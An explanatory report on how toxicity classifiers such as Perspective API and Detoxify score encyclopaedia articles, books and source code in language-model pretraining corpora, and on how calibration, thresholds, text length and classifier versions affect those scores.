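# Toxicity scores of encyclopaedias, books and source code in language-model training data, and how far the classifiers can be trusted

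## What a toxicity score is and what language models are trained on

Toxicity scoring runs an automatic classifier over a language model's training text to estimate how much of it is rude, hateful or otherwise offensive. Developers use the scores to describe their data and to decide what to leave out. The scores differ considerably between encyclopaedia articles, books and computer code, either because the texts differ in content, because the classifier misreads some kinds of text, or both. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing something about what the training data contains and how the classifier produces its scores.

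### The pretraining corpus

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, called the pretraining corpus, and then teach it to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

A pretraining corpus is a weighted mixture of sources. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes the mixture behind Gopher, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The corpus, MassiveText, holds 2.35 billion English-language documents, about 10.5 terabytes. Its sources include MassiveWeb, DeepMind's own collection of web pages; C4, an older web collection; and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The last column gives the rough average length of a document in each source, calculated by dividing tokens by documents.

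| Source | Documents | Tokens | Share of training | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb | 604 million | 506 billion | 48% | 840 |
| Books | 4 million | 560 billion | 27% | 140,000 |
| C4 | 361 million | 182 billion | 10% | 500 |
| News | 1.1 billion | 676 billion | 10% | 600 |
| GitHub | 142 million | 422 billion | 3% | 3,000 |
| Wikipedia | 6 million | 4 billion | 2% | 700 |

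A source's share of the training data has little to do with its size. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, about an eighth of what it had collected, and tuned each source's share to maximise performance on downstream tasks. GitHub takes up more disk space than any other source, but it supplied only about 9 billion tokens, about 2% of the code available. Wikipedia contained 4 billion tokens and supplied about 6 billion, so Gopher was trained on each article about one and a half times on average.

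These weights determine how much a scoring error affects the training data. If DeepMind kept the shares the same, a filter that wrongly rejected a tenth of the books would affect 2.7% of Gopher's training text, and the same error rate on code would affect 0.3%.

### From comments to a classifier

"Toxicity" has no settled definition, and *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) lists this inconsistency among the obstacles to preventing toxic output from language models. Many studies take their definition from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Perspective also separately scores insults,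 profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language.

This definition concerns the effect of a remark on the other people in a conversation. A novel or a piece of source code has no other participants who might leave, so applying the definition to a pretraining corpus stretches it.

Jigsaw built the service to help publishers moderate their comment sections. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, explains that a new comment scores higher the more it resembles comments that people called toxic. ModsysML's *Google*, a set-up guide for another moderation tool, reproduces developer documentation that describes how the scoring model is trained. Between three and ten crowd workers mark whether each comment is toxic. The label is the fraction who said yes, so a comment that six of ten raters found toxic gets 0.6. A model then learns to predict these labels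 from the text.

As of 2020 the English model was a convolutional neural network, a design that picks up short local patterns. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jigsaw had trained it on a proprietary collection of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The paper gives its AUC as 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 97 times in 100. A final step, isotonic regression, converts the raw outputs into probabilities by fitting a curve that never falls. This brings the numbers into line with observed frequencies without reversing the order of any comments.

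*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger model that Jigsaw later developed and trained on 38 million labelled records from the service's own traffic. The training data was still mainly short user-written text. The model's inputs were at most 512 bytes long, which is under a hundred words of English, whereas the average book in MassiveText is 140,000 tokens long. In December 2021 Jigsaw began using the model, but only for ten new languages, and kept the existing model for English.

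Perspective's full training data are private, but Jigsaw has published two large labelled collections of the same kind:

- About 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, which 5,000 crowd workers rated, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. An earlier collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, by Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had produced over 100,000 Wikipedia comments with labels for personal attacks.
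- About 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. They came from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, as *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) notes.

The comments in the first collection come from an archive of Wikipedia talk pages, according to the dataset's catalogue entry at TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A talk page is the discussion page behind an article, where editors argue over what the article should contain. A classifier with "Wikipedia" in its training data has therefore learned from these arguments and may never have processed an encyclopaedia article.

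Both collections were also used to train Detoxify, the main open alternative to Perspective. Unitary, a content-moderation company, released it in 2020 as three models. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the "original" model was trained on the Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" model on Civil Comments, and the "multilingual" model on both. Up to ten raters judged each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and the wording of the two toxic grades closely follows Jigsaw's definition. Agreement between Detoxify and Perspective about a book or a program is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share a definition of toxicity and were trained on largely similar types of data.

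### Reading the number

A toxicity score runs from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw intends it as a probability. In a GitHub discussion of Unitary's models, a user quotes Jigsaw's explanation that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Someone replying in the discussion interprets Detoxify's scores the same way.

The score estimates the share of readers who would recognise a text as toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that every reader recognises should score close to 1, while a vicious remark in coded language that half of readers miss should score about 0.5. There is also no single correct answer to whether a comment is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated.

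A classifier's scores can be read as probabilities only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match actual frequencies. For example, readers should judge about a fifth of all comments that score 0.2 to be toxic. Calibration depends on the kind of text. A classifier that is calibrated on news comments may be far off on poetry, and no one could tell from the scores alone.

Many uses need a yes-or-no answer, so the user picks a *threshold*, the score at which a text starts to count as toxic. A text that scores 0.6 is toxic at the threshold of 0.5 that Gehman and colleagues used, but not at 0.9. The documentation that ModsysML copied recommends trying 0.7 or 0.9 for research on harassment. For filtering potentially toxic content out of machine-learning data, it recommends 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias.

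A *false positive* is a harmless text that scores above the threshold. Detoxify's developers say in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". Perspective had a similar problem with words for race, religion and gender. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that Jigsaw audited the model's training data a second time and found that most of the comments containing such words were labelled toxic, so the model had learned to associate those words with toxicity.

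*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that really are toxic: if a filter flags 100 documents and 80 deserve it, precision is 80%. It depends on the classifier, but also on the *base rate*, the share of toxic texts in the source to begin with. If 10 in every 10,000 manuals are toxic, the base rate for manuals is 0.1%. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for the fraction of toxic texts that the classifier catches, and $f$ for the fraction of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Then

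$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 forum posts, of which 1,000 are toxic, it flags 900 toxic posts and 90 harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) is 91%. In 10,000 manuals, of which 10 are toxic, it flags 9 toxic manuals and about 100 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 8% even though its error rates are the same. In any source with little toxic text, even a small rate of false flags can produce most of the flags.

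The calculation holds $r$ and $f$ fixed, but they may also change when the classifier is applied to *out-of-domain* text, which is text unlike any in its training data. Source code, Victorian novels and television news are all out-of-domain for a classifier of online comments. A study in the AI Incident Database compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in a month of three American news programmes. People perceived significant differences between the programmes, but Perspective could not reliably distinguish them.

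Toxicity scores can still be reliable on text other than online comments. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers judged 100 documents of ordinary web text by hand and found 88% pairwise agreement with Perspective. Agreement was 80% on 100 texts that the language model GPT-2 had generated. These samples are small, but they suggest that one has to check the scores separately for each kind of text.

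Toxicity classifiers are also narrower than the safety classifiers in some newer data pipelines. A safety classifier detects categories of dangerous or unwanted content, such as instructions for making weapons or encouragement of self-harm, whatever the tone. A toxicity classifier should give "you are an idiot" a high score and a politely written recipe for a nerve agent a low one, while a safety classifier should do the reverse. A low toxicity score is therefore no evidence that a document is safe to train on.

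### Changing versions and the end of Perspective API

Perspective is used beyond comment moderation. Lucy Vasserman, who led its engineering at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data (Tech Brew, *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research.

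It is seriously flawed as a standard because Jigsaw retrains the models without always telling users and does not let them call earlier versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset of sentences from web pages, each split into an opening and a continuation. When Gehman and colleagues published the dataset in 2020, 21,744 of the openings scored above 0.5, but only 11,676 did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023.

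Some of the largest drops were clearly corrections. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about an operating system for microcontrollers fell from 0.77 to 0.02. We can't estimate from such extreme cases what fraction of the roughly 10,000 reversals were corrections. But they show that the older version gave high scores to some harmless technical prose, so a corpus measurement from around 2020 may contain errors that a later version would not make. Two studies that both report "Perspective scores" may in effect have used different classifiers.

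Perspective API will stay in service only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers who want to rescore an old corpus with it have to do so by then. Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. Detoxify's models remain available for download, so researchers can still repeat measurements that used them.

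## What has been measured in encyclopaedias, books and code

In three studies, researchers ran Perspective over large pretraining corpora and reported the results by source. Wikipedia scored low and books scored high in all three, but code was less consistent. GitHub was one of the two highest-scoring sources in Gopher's corpus and one of the lowest in an NVIDIA corpus. In the Pile, a public collection of training text, code scored close to average. The studies differed widely in the length of the texts scored and also used different statistics, and either difference can change a source's ranking.

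### Short spans from Gopher's corpus

Rae and colleagues sampled 200,000 documents from each source in MassiveText and took random spans of up to 100 tokens from them, dropping incomplete sentences. In English prose, a span was at most about 420 bytes, roughly a short paragraph. They then discarded spans until each source had the same weight in the sample as in Gopher's training data, measured in tokens rather than documents so that books would not count for more than they had in training.

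The mean score across this mixture was 0.098 and the median was 0.068. About 95% of the spans scored below 0.3, and 0.8% scored above 0.5. The median is a useful baseline for the other figures in this section because it shows that Perspective normally gives unremarkable text a score such as 0.05 or 0.1.

Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Rae and colleagues repeated their measurement of Gopher's corpus on whole documents, as Gehman and colleagues had done, and got 0.6%, a seventh of the GPT-2 figure. They suggest that DeepMind's different principles for selecting text may explain the gap. A change in the classifier may also have contributed, since Gehman and colleagues did their scoring in 2020. But even a drop as large as the 46% that Pozzobon and colleagues found for sentence openings would only reduce 4.3% to 2.3%,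 still almost four times the figure for Gopher's corpus.

Wikipedia had the lowest scores of the six sources, and Books and GitHub had the highest. The per-source results appear only as plotted distributions and a ranking in words, but the figures for the whole mixture limit how many book spans could have scored above 0.5, the usual threshold. Across the mixture, 0.8% of spans scored above 0.5, and Books supplied 27% of the training tokens. If all of those high-scoring spans had come from books, they would make up about 3% of the book total (0.8% divided by 27%), so at least 97% of book spans scored below the threshold.

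The same method gives an upper limit on the mean score. Books could have averaged at most 0.36, and only if every other source scored zero. If the other sources averaged 0.07, books averaged about 0.17. The calculation is much less informative for GitHub, which supplied only 3% of the tokens. As many as 27% of its spans could have scored above 0.5 without pushing the overall share above 0.8%.

Rae and colleagues suggest that GitHub's scores may reflect the classifier's uncertainty about an unfamiliar type of text, but they do not suggest this about books.

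DeepMind also prepared the ranked sources differently. It removed web pages from MassiveWeb if Google's SafeSearch filter had flagged them as adult content, but that filter does not cover books. The filtering may therefore account for some of the difference between books and web pages in the ranking. MassiveText's books also date from 1500 to 2008, a much wider range than the web pages or the code.

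### Longer samples from NVIDIA's corpus

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored a corpus of 339 billion tokens for toxicity. The corpus combined fifteen datasets, eleven of them from the Pile, and most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers wanted to label toxic text for a model during training, so they split the documents into samples of 2,000 tokens, close to the longest input their models could take, and scored each sample separately. A sample of English prose is around 8,600 bytes long, about twenty times the length of a Gopher span.

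In the whole corpus, 73.6% of the samples scored below 0.2 and 4.14% scored above 0.5. The share at or above 0.5 varied a great deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Samples at or above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus2 | unpublished books | 18% |
| CC-Stories | story-like web pages | 11% |
| GitHub | source code | under 1% |
| Stack Exchange | questions and answers, many about programming | under 1% |
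| Wikipedia | encyclopaedia articles | under 1% |
| ArXiv | scientific preprints | under 1% |
| PubMed Abstracts | summaries of biomedical papers | under 1% |
| NIH ExPorter | descriptions of medical research grants | 0.1% |

GitHub and Wikipedia are at opposite ends of Gopher's ranking, but here both are near the bottom.

The 18% figure for BookCorpus2 does not represent books in general. The same corpus also contained two other book datasets: Books3, a large collection of general literature, and a set of pre-1919 books digitised by Project Gutenberg. Neither is among the two highest datasets or among those below 1%, so each must be between 1% and 11%. BookCorpus2's share of high-scoring text was therefore at least seven percentage points higher than that of either dataset. It was also about six times the highest share arithmetically possible for Gopher's books.

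The amount of text counted as toxic depends heavily on the threshold. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the share of toxic samples from 4.14% to 8.07%. A classifier that scored every text 0.1 higher would have the same effect with the threshold left at 0.5.

### Whole documents in the Pile

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to score the Pile, document by document, for toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content. The Pile contains about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, and its compilers had already left out some candidate sources as too toxic or explicit. The researchers sorted the 22 sources into nine groups and reported each group's mean score as a multiple of the mean for the whole Pile, so a value of 2 in the table below would mean twice the Pile's average.

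| Group | Toxicity | Profanity | Sexually explicit | Document length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | over 5 |
| Social (emails, chat logs, subtitles) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Common Crawl | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Code and mathematics | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Academic papers | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | over 5 |
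| Legal | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| PubMed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *Mean for the Pile* | *0.15* | *0.11* | *0.12* | *6,154 characters* |

Multiplying the ratios by the Pile's mean gives average scores of about 0.09 for Wikipedia, 0.15 for code and 0.5 for books. Books score far higher than every other group on all three measures. The difference is also much larger than any in Gopher's corpus, where books could not have averaged more than 0.36.

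Code's mean toxicity score is typical for the Pile but about two-thirds higher than Wikipedia's. Code also scores higher than Wikipedia in Gopher's corpus. The Pile's code group includes Stack Exchange and a dataset of mathematical problems as well as GitHub, so GitHub's own mean could be higher or lower than the group's 0.15.

Academic papers, mostly preprints in mathematics, physics, computer science and philosophy, have slightly below-average toxicity scores but 1.6 times the average profanity score. Web pages from Common Crawl have 1.0 times the average. Academic papers are unlikely to contain more profanity than web pages, so some of this difference is probably classifier error. Code shows a milder version of the same pattern, with average toxicity but 1.4 times the average profanity score. Longpre and colleagues warn that they have no ground truth, and that they call a document "toxic"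 if it triggers the classifier, whether or not a human reader would agree.

Books have the highest average toxicity score, but most of the Pile's high-scoring text comes from other groups of documents. Documents that scored above 0.5 held 19.3% of the Pile's tokens, while books made up 6.9% of the tokens in the version that Longpre and colleagues used for training. Even if every book had scored above 0.5, the other groups would have supplied the remaining 12.4 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds of the high-scoring text.

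### How a source can have a high mean and nothing above the threshold

Rae and colleagues ranked GitHub by its overall distribution of scores, while Prabhumoye and colleagues reported the share of samples that scored 0.5 or higher. Two sources can rank in opposite orders on these two measures.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every span of code scores 0.20. Among book spans, 90% score 0.08 and the other 10% score 0.60. The mean for books is then

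$$0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.132.$$

| | Mean | Median | Share at or above 0.5 | Share at or above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% | 100% |
| Books | 0.13 | 0.08 | 10% | 10% |

Code looks more toxic than books by both the mean and the median. A threshold of 0.5 flags one book span in ten as toxic and none of the code. At a threshold of 0.15, code again looks more toxic, and a filter would delete all of it.

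The general relationship is simple. Let $S$ be the score of a randomly chosen piece of text and let $P(S \ge t)$ be the share of texts that score at least $t$. For any score between 0 and 1,

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^1 P(S \ge t)\,dt.$$

If one plots the share of scores above every possible threshold, the mean score is the area under the curve, and the share above 0.5 is the curve's height at 0.5. For the invented code, the curve stays at 100% up to 0.20 and then falls to zero, which gives an area of 0.20. For the invented books, it falls to 10% at 0.08 and stays there until 0.60, which gives an area of $0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.52 = 0.132$. The code therefore has a higher mean than the books, even though none of its scores exceed 0.5 and 10% of the books' scores do.

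Something similar happens in real corpora. Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile and C4 after removing documents at several thresholds, and the amounts they removed give part of this curve for each corpus. The table compares these amounts with the corresponding figures for Gopher's mixture and NVIDIA's corpus. A dash means there is no matching figure.

| Threshold | Gopher's mixture, share of spans | NVIDIA's corpus, share of samples | The Pile, share of tokens | C4, share of tokens |
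|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 15% | 40% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 4% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.7 | – | – | 9% | 14% |
| 0.9 | – | – | 3% | 5% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the Pile and C4 have practically the same amount of high-scoring text, but at 0.9, C4 has about twice as much.

The available numbers for code fit the invented example fairly well. In the Pile, the code group has a mean of about 0.15. In NVIDIA's corpus, which took its GitHub and Stack Exchange data from the Pile, under 1% of the samples from each reached 0.5. A few very toxic files can't produce such a mean, because even if 1% of the code had the maximum score of 1, it would contribute only 0.01. The other 99% would still have to average about 0.14, twice the median for Gopher's mixture. The mean for code therefore seems to come from slightly raised scores on many ordinary files.

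The calculation assumes that scores from two studies are on the same scale, and it does not account for the mathematical problems in the code group. It also doesn't prove that GitHub's spans in Gopher's corpus had the same kind of distribution. But it shows that the two rankings of GitHub need not conflict, because code can score higher than most text and still almost never cross the threshold.

Books have a high mean toxicity score in the Pile, and the share of BookCorpus2 that scores above 0.5 is also high. Wikipedia is low on both measures. The choice of statistic changes the size of the difference between these two sources, but not its direction.

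### The amount of text behind each score

The three studies also differ in how much text the classifier received at a time, and a limit in tokens gives code less text than prose. Tokenizers pack common English words into single tokens but break code into small pieces. Rae and colleagues' tokenizer averaged 4.18 bytes per token on Wikipedia, 4.23 on books and 2.07 on code. A full span of 100 tokens was therefore about 420 bytes of prose or 210 bytes of code, which is perhaps half a dozen lines of a program, scored without the rest of the file. Dropping incomplete sentences may have shortened some code spans further, since code has few sentences in the usual sense.

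The samples in NVIDIA's corpus had the same imbalance. Its tokenizer was the same type as GPT-2's, which averages 2.35 bytes per token for code and 4.31 for Wikipedia. At those rates, 2,000 tokens come to about 4,700 bytes of code or 8,600 of Wikipedia. But 4,700 bytes is a substantial part of a program, and more than twenty times what the classifier received from Gopher's GitHub data.

Prabhumoye and colleagues tested whether a document's length changes its score. They took ten documents of under 10,000 characters and scored each one whole, in pieces of 2,000 characters and in pieces of 5,000 characters. They averaged the scores of the pieces, giving longer pieces more weight. The words were the same each time, so the results would have been nearly identical if length had no effect on the classifier.

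The results for the five documents that were longer than 5,000 characters were:

| Length in characters | Whole document | Pieces of 5,000 | Pieces of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,964 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 7,053 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 9,644 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 9,820 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 9,917 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

All five documents scored higher in pieces than whole, although the difference for one was tiny in pieces of 5,000 characters. The longest document's score nearly tripled when the researchers cut it in two, moving it from sixth-highest of the ten to third-highest. The average score across all ten documents rose by about a third, from 0.139 for whole documents to 0.188 for pieces of 2,000 characters.

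If shorter pieces generally score higher, the shortness of Gopher's code spans would have raised their scores relative to Wikipedia's, which could plausibly have contributed to GitHub's high ranking. The evidence for this is thin, because the test covered only ten documents and even its smallest full pieces were about ten times as long as a Gopher code span.

Length can't be the only reason that code scores higher than Wikipedia, either. In the Pile, the average document in the code group is slightly longer than the average Wikipedia article (around 3,700 characters versus around 3,100), but code still had the higher mean toxicity score.

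Scores for books are harder to explain. The books in the Pile averaged about 0.5 when scored as documents, far above the plausible average for Gopher's book spans, yet the test on ten documents suggests that larger pieces of text get lower scores. The two collections contain different books, which may explain some of the difference, and the scoring method may explain some too. Perspective accepts at most 20 kilobytes of text per request, which is only a few pages of a novel. To score a whole novel with the public service, one has to use an extract or combine separate scores, and the result depends on the choice of extract or combination.

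Length alone does not give a document a high score. Academic papers in the Pile are also more than five times the average length, but their mean toxicity is 0.9 times the average. Within some sources, though, longer documents tend to score higher. In C4, which is all web pages, high-toxicity documents are 2.5 times as long as the average document. The classifier may be responding to length itself, or long web pages may more often contain stories and arguments.

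### Counting documents or counting pieces

The share of text counted as toxic depends on whether one counts samples or documents, even when the scores are identical. A hypothetical corpus might contain 99 harmless web pages and one novel. Each web page fits into a single sample, while the novel has 120,000 tokens and makes 60 samples, of which 11 score above 0.5. The toxic share is then 11 of 159 samples, or about 7%, but only 1% or 0% of documents, depending on whether the novel as a whole scores above 0.5.

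Prabhumoye and colleagues also scored whole documents in NVIDIA's corpus to compare with earlier work, and 2.5% of them scored above 0.5, compared with 4.14% of the samples. Splitting a document can change its scores, as the test on ten documents showed, and it also means that long documents are counted more times. The size of each effect cannot be worked out from these two percentages alone.

The choice between counting spans and counting documents mattered less for Gopher's corpus, where 0.8% of spans and 0.6% of documents scored above 0.5. The figures of 19% for the Pile and 24% for C4 count all the tokens in every document that scored above the threshold. If a long document scores 0.51, even the tokens in its harmless chapters count as toxic. High-toxicity documents in the Pile are 3.5 times as long as the average document, so counting by tokens gives a much higher figure than counting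 by documents would. The table of thresholds therefore doesn't show that the Pile is over twenty times as toxic as Gopher's training data.

### Different classifiers, different dates

All three studies used Perspective, but they may have used different versions of it. The Gopher paper dates from 2021 and the other two from 2023, so Jigsaw may have retrained its models in between. Prabhumoye and colleagues note that Perspective's scores may change over time, and they compare only relative changes between their results and earlier work.

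A new version of Jigsaw's classifier could have affected code especially, because one of the largest score drops that Pozzobon and colleagues found was for a sentence about microcontrollers. If retraining lowered the scores of technical text more than those of novels, GitHub would have moved down the ranking even though the code and the statistic stayed the same. Nobody outside Jigsaw can check this by rerunning the Gopher measurement, because they don't have access to the old models.

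Toxicity scores also vary with the age of the text. Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 from web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The 2013 and 2016 versions had a mean toxicity score 1.3 times that of the 2019 version (about 0.21 compared with 0.16). The 2022 version was level with the 2019 version. The difference between the older and newer versions is about three times the one between Common Crawl and code in the Pile.

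One could separate most of these effects by cutting a single set of GitHub files and Wikipedia articles to the same length in bytes and scoring them on the same day, both whole and in pieces. The full distribution of scores for each source would show whether code has many slightly raised scores or a few very high ones.

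## The view that the classifier is misreading unfamiliar text

One explanation for the high scores is that the classifier misreads text that differs from online comments. If so, the scores for code, and perhaps for books, reflect Perspective's training more than the content of the programs or novels.

### The conjecture in the Gopher paper

In one sentence of an appendix, Rae and colleagues write that GitHub's raised scores "can potentially be explained with out-of-domain application of the toxicity classifier", which makes its predictions more uncertain. The sentence mentions only GitHub. A figure caption in the same paper names Books and GitHub as the highest-scoring sources and adds that "the latter" may reflect the classifier's uncertainty about a different type of text. "The latter" could mean GitHub alone or the high scores of both, but the first reading matches the appendix, so the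 paper is weak support for applying the explanation to books.

This was a conjecture, and Rae and colleagues report no test of it. It also doesn't explain why the errors would raise the average score. If a classifier is uncertain about programs, one might expect some of its scores to be too low and others too high, with little effect on the average.

### How unfamiliar text raises the score

During training, the classifier learns to give higher scores to text with patterns common in toxic comments and lower scores to text with patterns common in harmless ones. A pattern can raise the score without being offensive, as words for race, religion and gender did in Perspective.

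Source code lacks some of these patterns and uses others with a different meaning. A program presumably contains few of the conversational phrases that lower a harmless comment's score, but it does contain words such as "kill", which programmers use for stopping a process. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) tried classifiers on programmers' messages and found that "kill" misled most of them. Old printed text has its own misleading patterns, such as heavy use of capital letters, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024).

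A simplified calculation shows why such errors raise the average. Many classifiers add up the evidence in a text to get an internal total $z$, which can be any number, and then convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A clearly harmless comment with $z=-3$ scores 0.05. Suppose unfamiliar texts are just as harmless, but misleading patterns raise $z$ by 2 in half of them and lower it by 2 in the other half. Their scores are then 0.27 and 0.01, which average 0.14, almost three times the original score. The errors cancel out in $z$ but not in the scores, because a score near zero can rise further than it can fall. If every text in a source were toxic, the same errors would lower the average. More uncertainty therefore raises a source's average only if most of its text is harmless, as proponents of this view assume about code.

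If a text gives no evidence either way, a classifier should ideally score it at the frequency of toxicity in its training data. That frequency is 9.6% in the collection of Wikipedia talk-page comments, according to *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021). A classifier trained on those comments would then give every unintelligible file about 0.1, compared with a median of 0.07 for Gopher's mixture. Neural networks don't reliably behave this way, so this only illustrates how a harmless file could get an above-average score.

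Kivlichan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw and Google, also measured how badly a classifier does after a fairly small change in the type of text. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia talk pages, then tested it on a million comments from news sites. Its AUC, which measures how reliably it scores toxic comments above harmless ones, fell from 0.97 to 0.78. The rise in its accuracy from 92% to 96% is misleading. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate.

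In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) found a larger drop with a smaller relative of BERT trained on news comments. The model's AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.94 on other news comments but 0.56 on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. Part of this drop probably comes from a change in the labels, because the HateXplain test counted only hate speech as toxic and treated merely offensive posts as harmless.

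In both experiments the new text still came from online discussions, which are much closer to the training data than a program or a novel is. But a lower AUC only means that the classifier ranks texts less well. Whether its scores are too high is a question of calibration, which AUC doesn't measure.

### What a source's average score should mean

If a classifier is calibrated on a source, its mean score equals the share of that source's texts that are toxic. Let $S$ be the score of a random text, and let $Y$ be 1 if the text is toxic and 0 if it isn't. Calibration means that $P(Y=1 \mid S=s)=s$ for every score $s$. Averaging over all the texts then gives

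$$\text{mean score} = E[S] = E[P(Y=1 \mid S)] = P(Y=1).$$

In the Pile, the mean score was about 0.15 for the group containing code and mathematics. If Perspective were calibrated on that group, a random reader would find a random document from it toxic about 15% of the time. For Wikipedia, with a mean of 0.09, the figure would be 9%. Neither figure is believable, since programs and encyclopaedia articles rarely contain rude language.

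This is a strong argument for the view, and it requires no new data. But it applies to Wikipedia as well as to code, so it shows that Perspective overstates toxicity in both. The view explains why GitHub ranks above Wikipedia only if the overstatement is larger for code, which the argument doesn't show.

Some overstatement appears even when the classifier reads the new text as well as it reads comments. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic and that the classifier is calibrated on them, so 20% of the comments that score 0.2 are toxic. The odds that such a comment is toxic are 1 to 4, while the odds for a random comment are 1 to 9, so a score of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 2.25. Now take a source where only one text in 1,000 is toxic, and let the score carry the same evidence as before. The odds are then

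$$2.25 \times \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 0.00225,$$

and only about 0.2% of the texts that score 0.2 are toxic. The score is about 90 times too high as a probability, purely because the base rate is lower.

However, a lower base rate can't by itself explain why code has a higher mean score than Wikipedia. If harmless programs and harmless articles both scored like harmless comments, two sources with almost no toxic text would have almost the same mean. So either harmless code scores higher than harmless articles, or code contains more toxic text.

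Wu and Resnick (2024) show in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* how large these errors can be. They simulated 20,000 items, 20% of them truly positive (toxic, in this application), and scored them with a classifier that separated the two classes well but was not calibrated. Averaging the raw scores gave an estimate of 39.68%, almost double the true figure. The harmless items averaged about 0.29, and because there were four times as many of them, they contributed more to the estimate than the toxic items did.

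The researchers then took true labels for a sample of up to 2,000 items, fitted a calibration curve (the share of toxic items at each score) and used it to correct the scores. The estimate became 20.40%. But the curve worked less well on a second simulated dataset, in which 60% of the items were toxic. It gave an estimate of 52.63%, and the same procedure with a weaker classifier gave 23.91%. Jigsaw fitted its own calibration of Perspective to comments, so it may likewise not hold for a source with a very different base rate.

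Wu and Resnick also tested Perspective on real Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments about news stories. Five crowd workers judged each of about 1,150 comments per platform, using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the majority decided the label. On all three platforms, the share of comments labelled toxic was below the score at every point on the fitted curve. The majority vote can't fully explain this, because it would lower the share for scores under 0.5 but raise it for scores over 0.5.

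The curves also differed between platforms. A YouTube comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. The overstatement was larger before May 2022, when Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores. The Gopher paper came out before that change.

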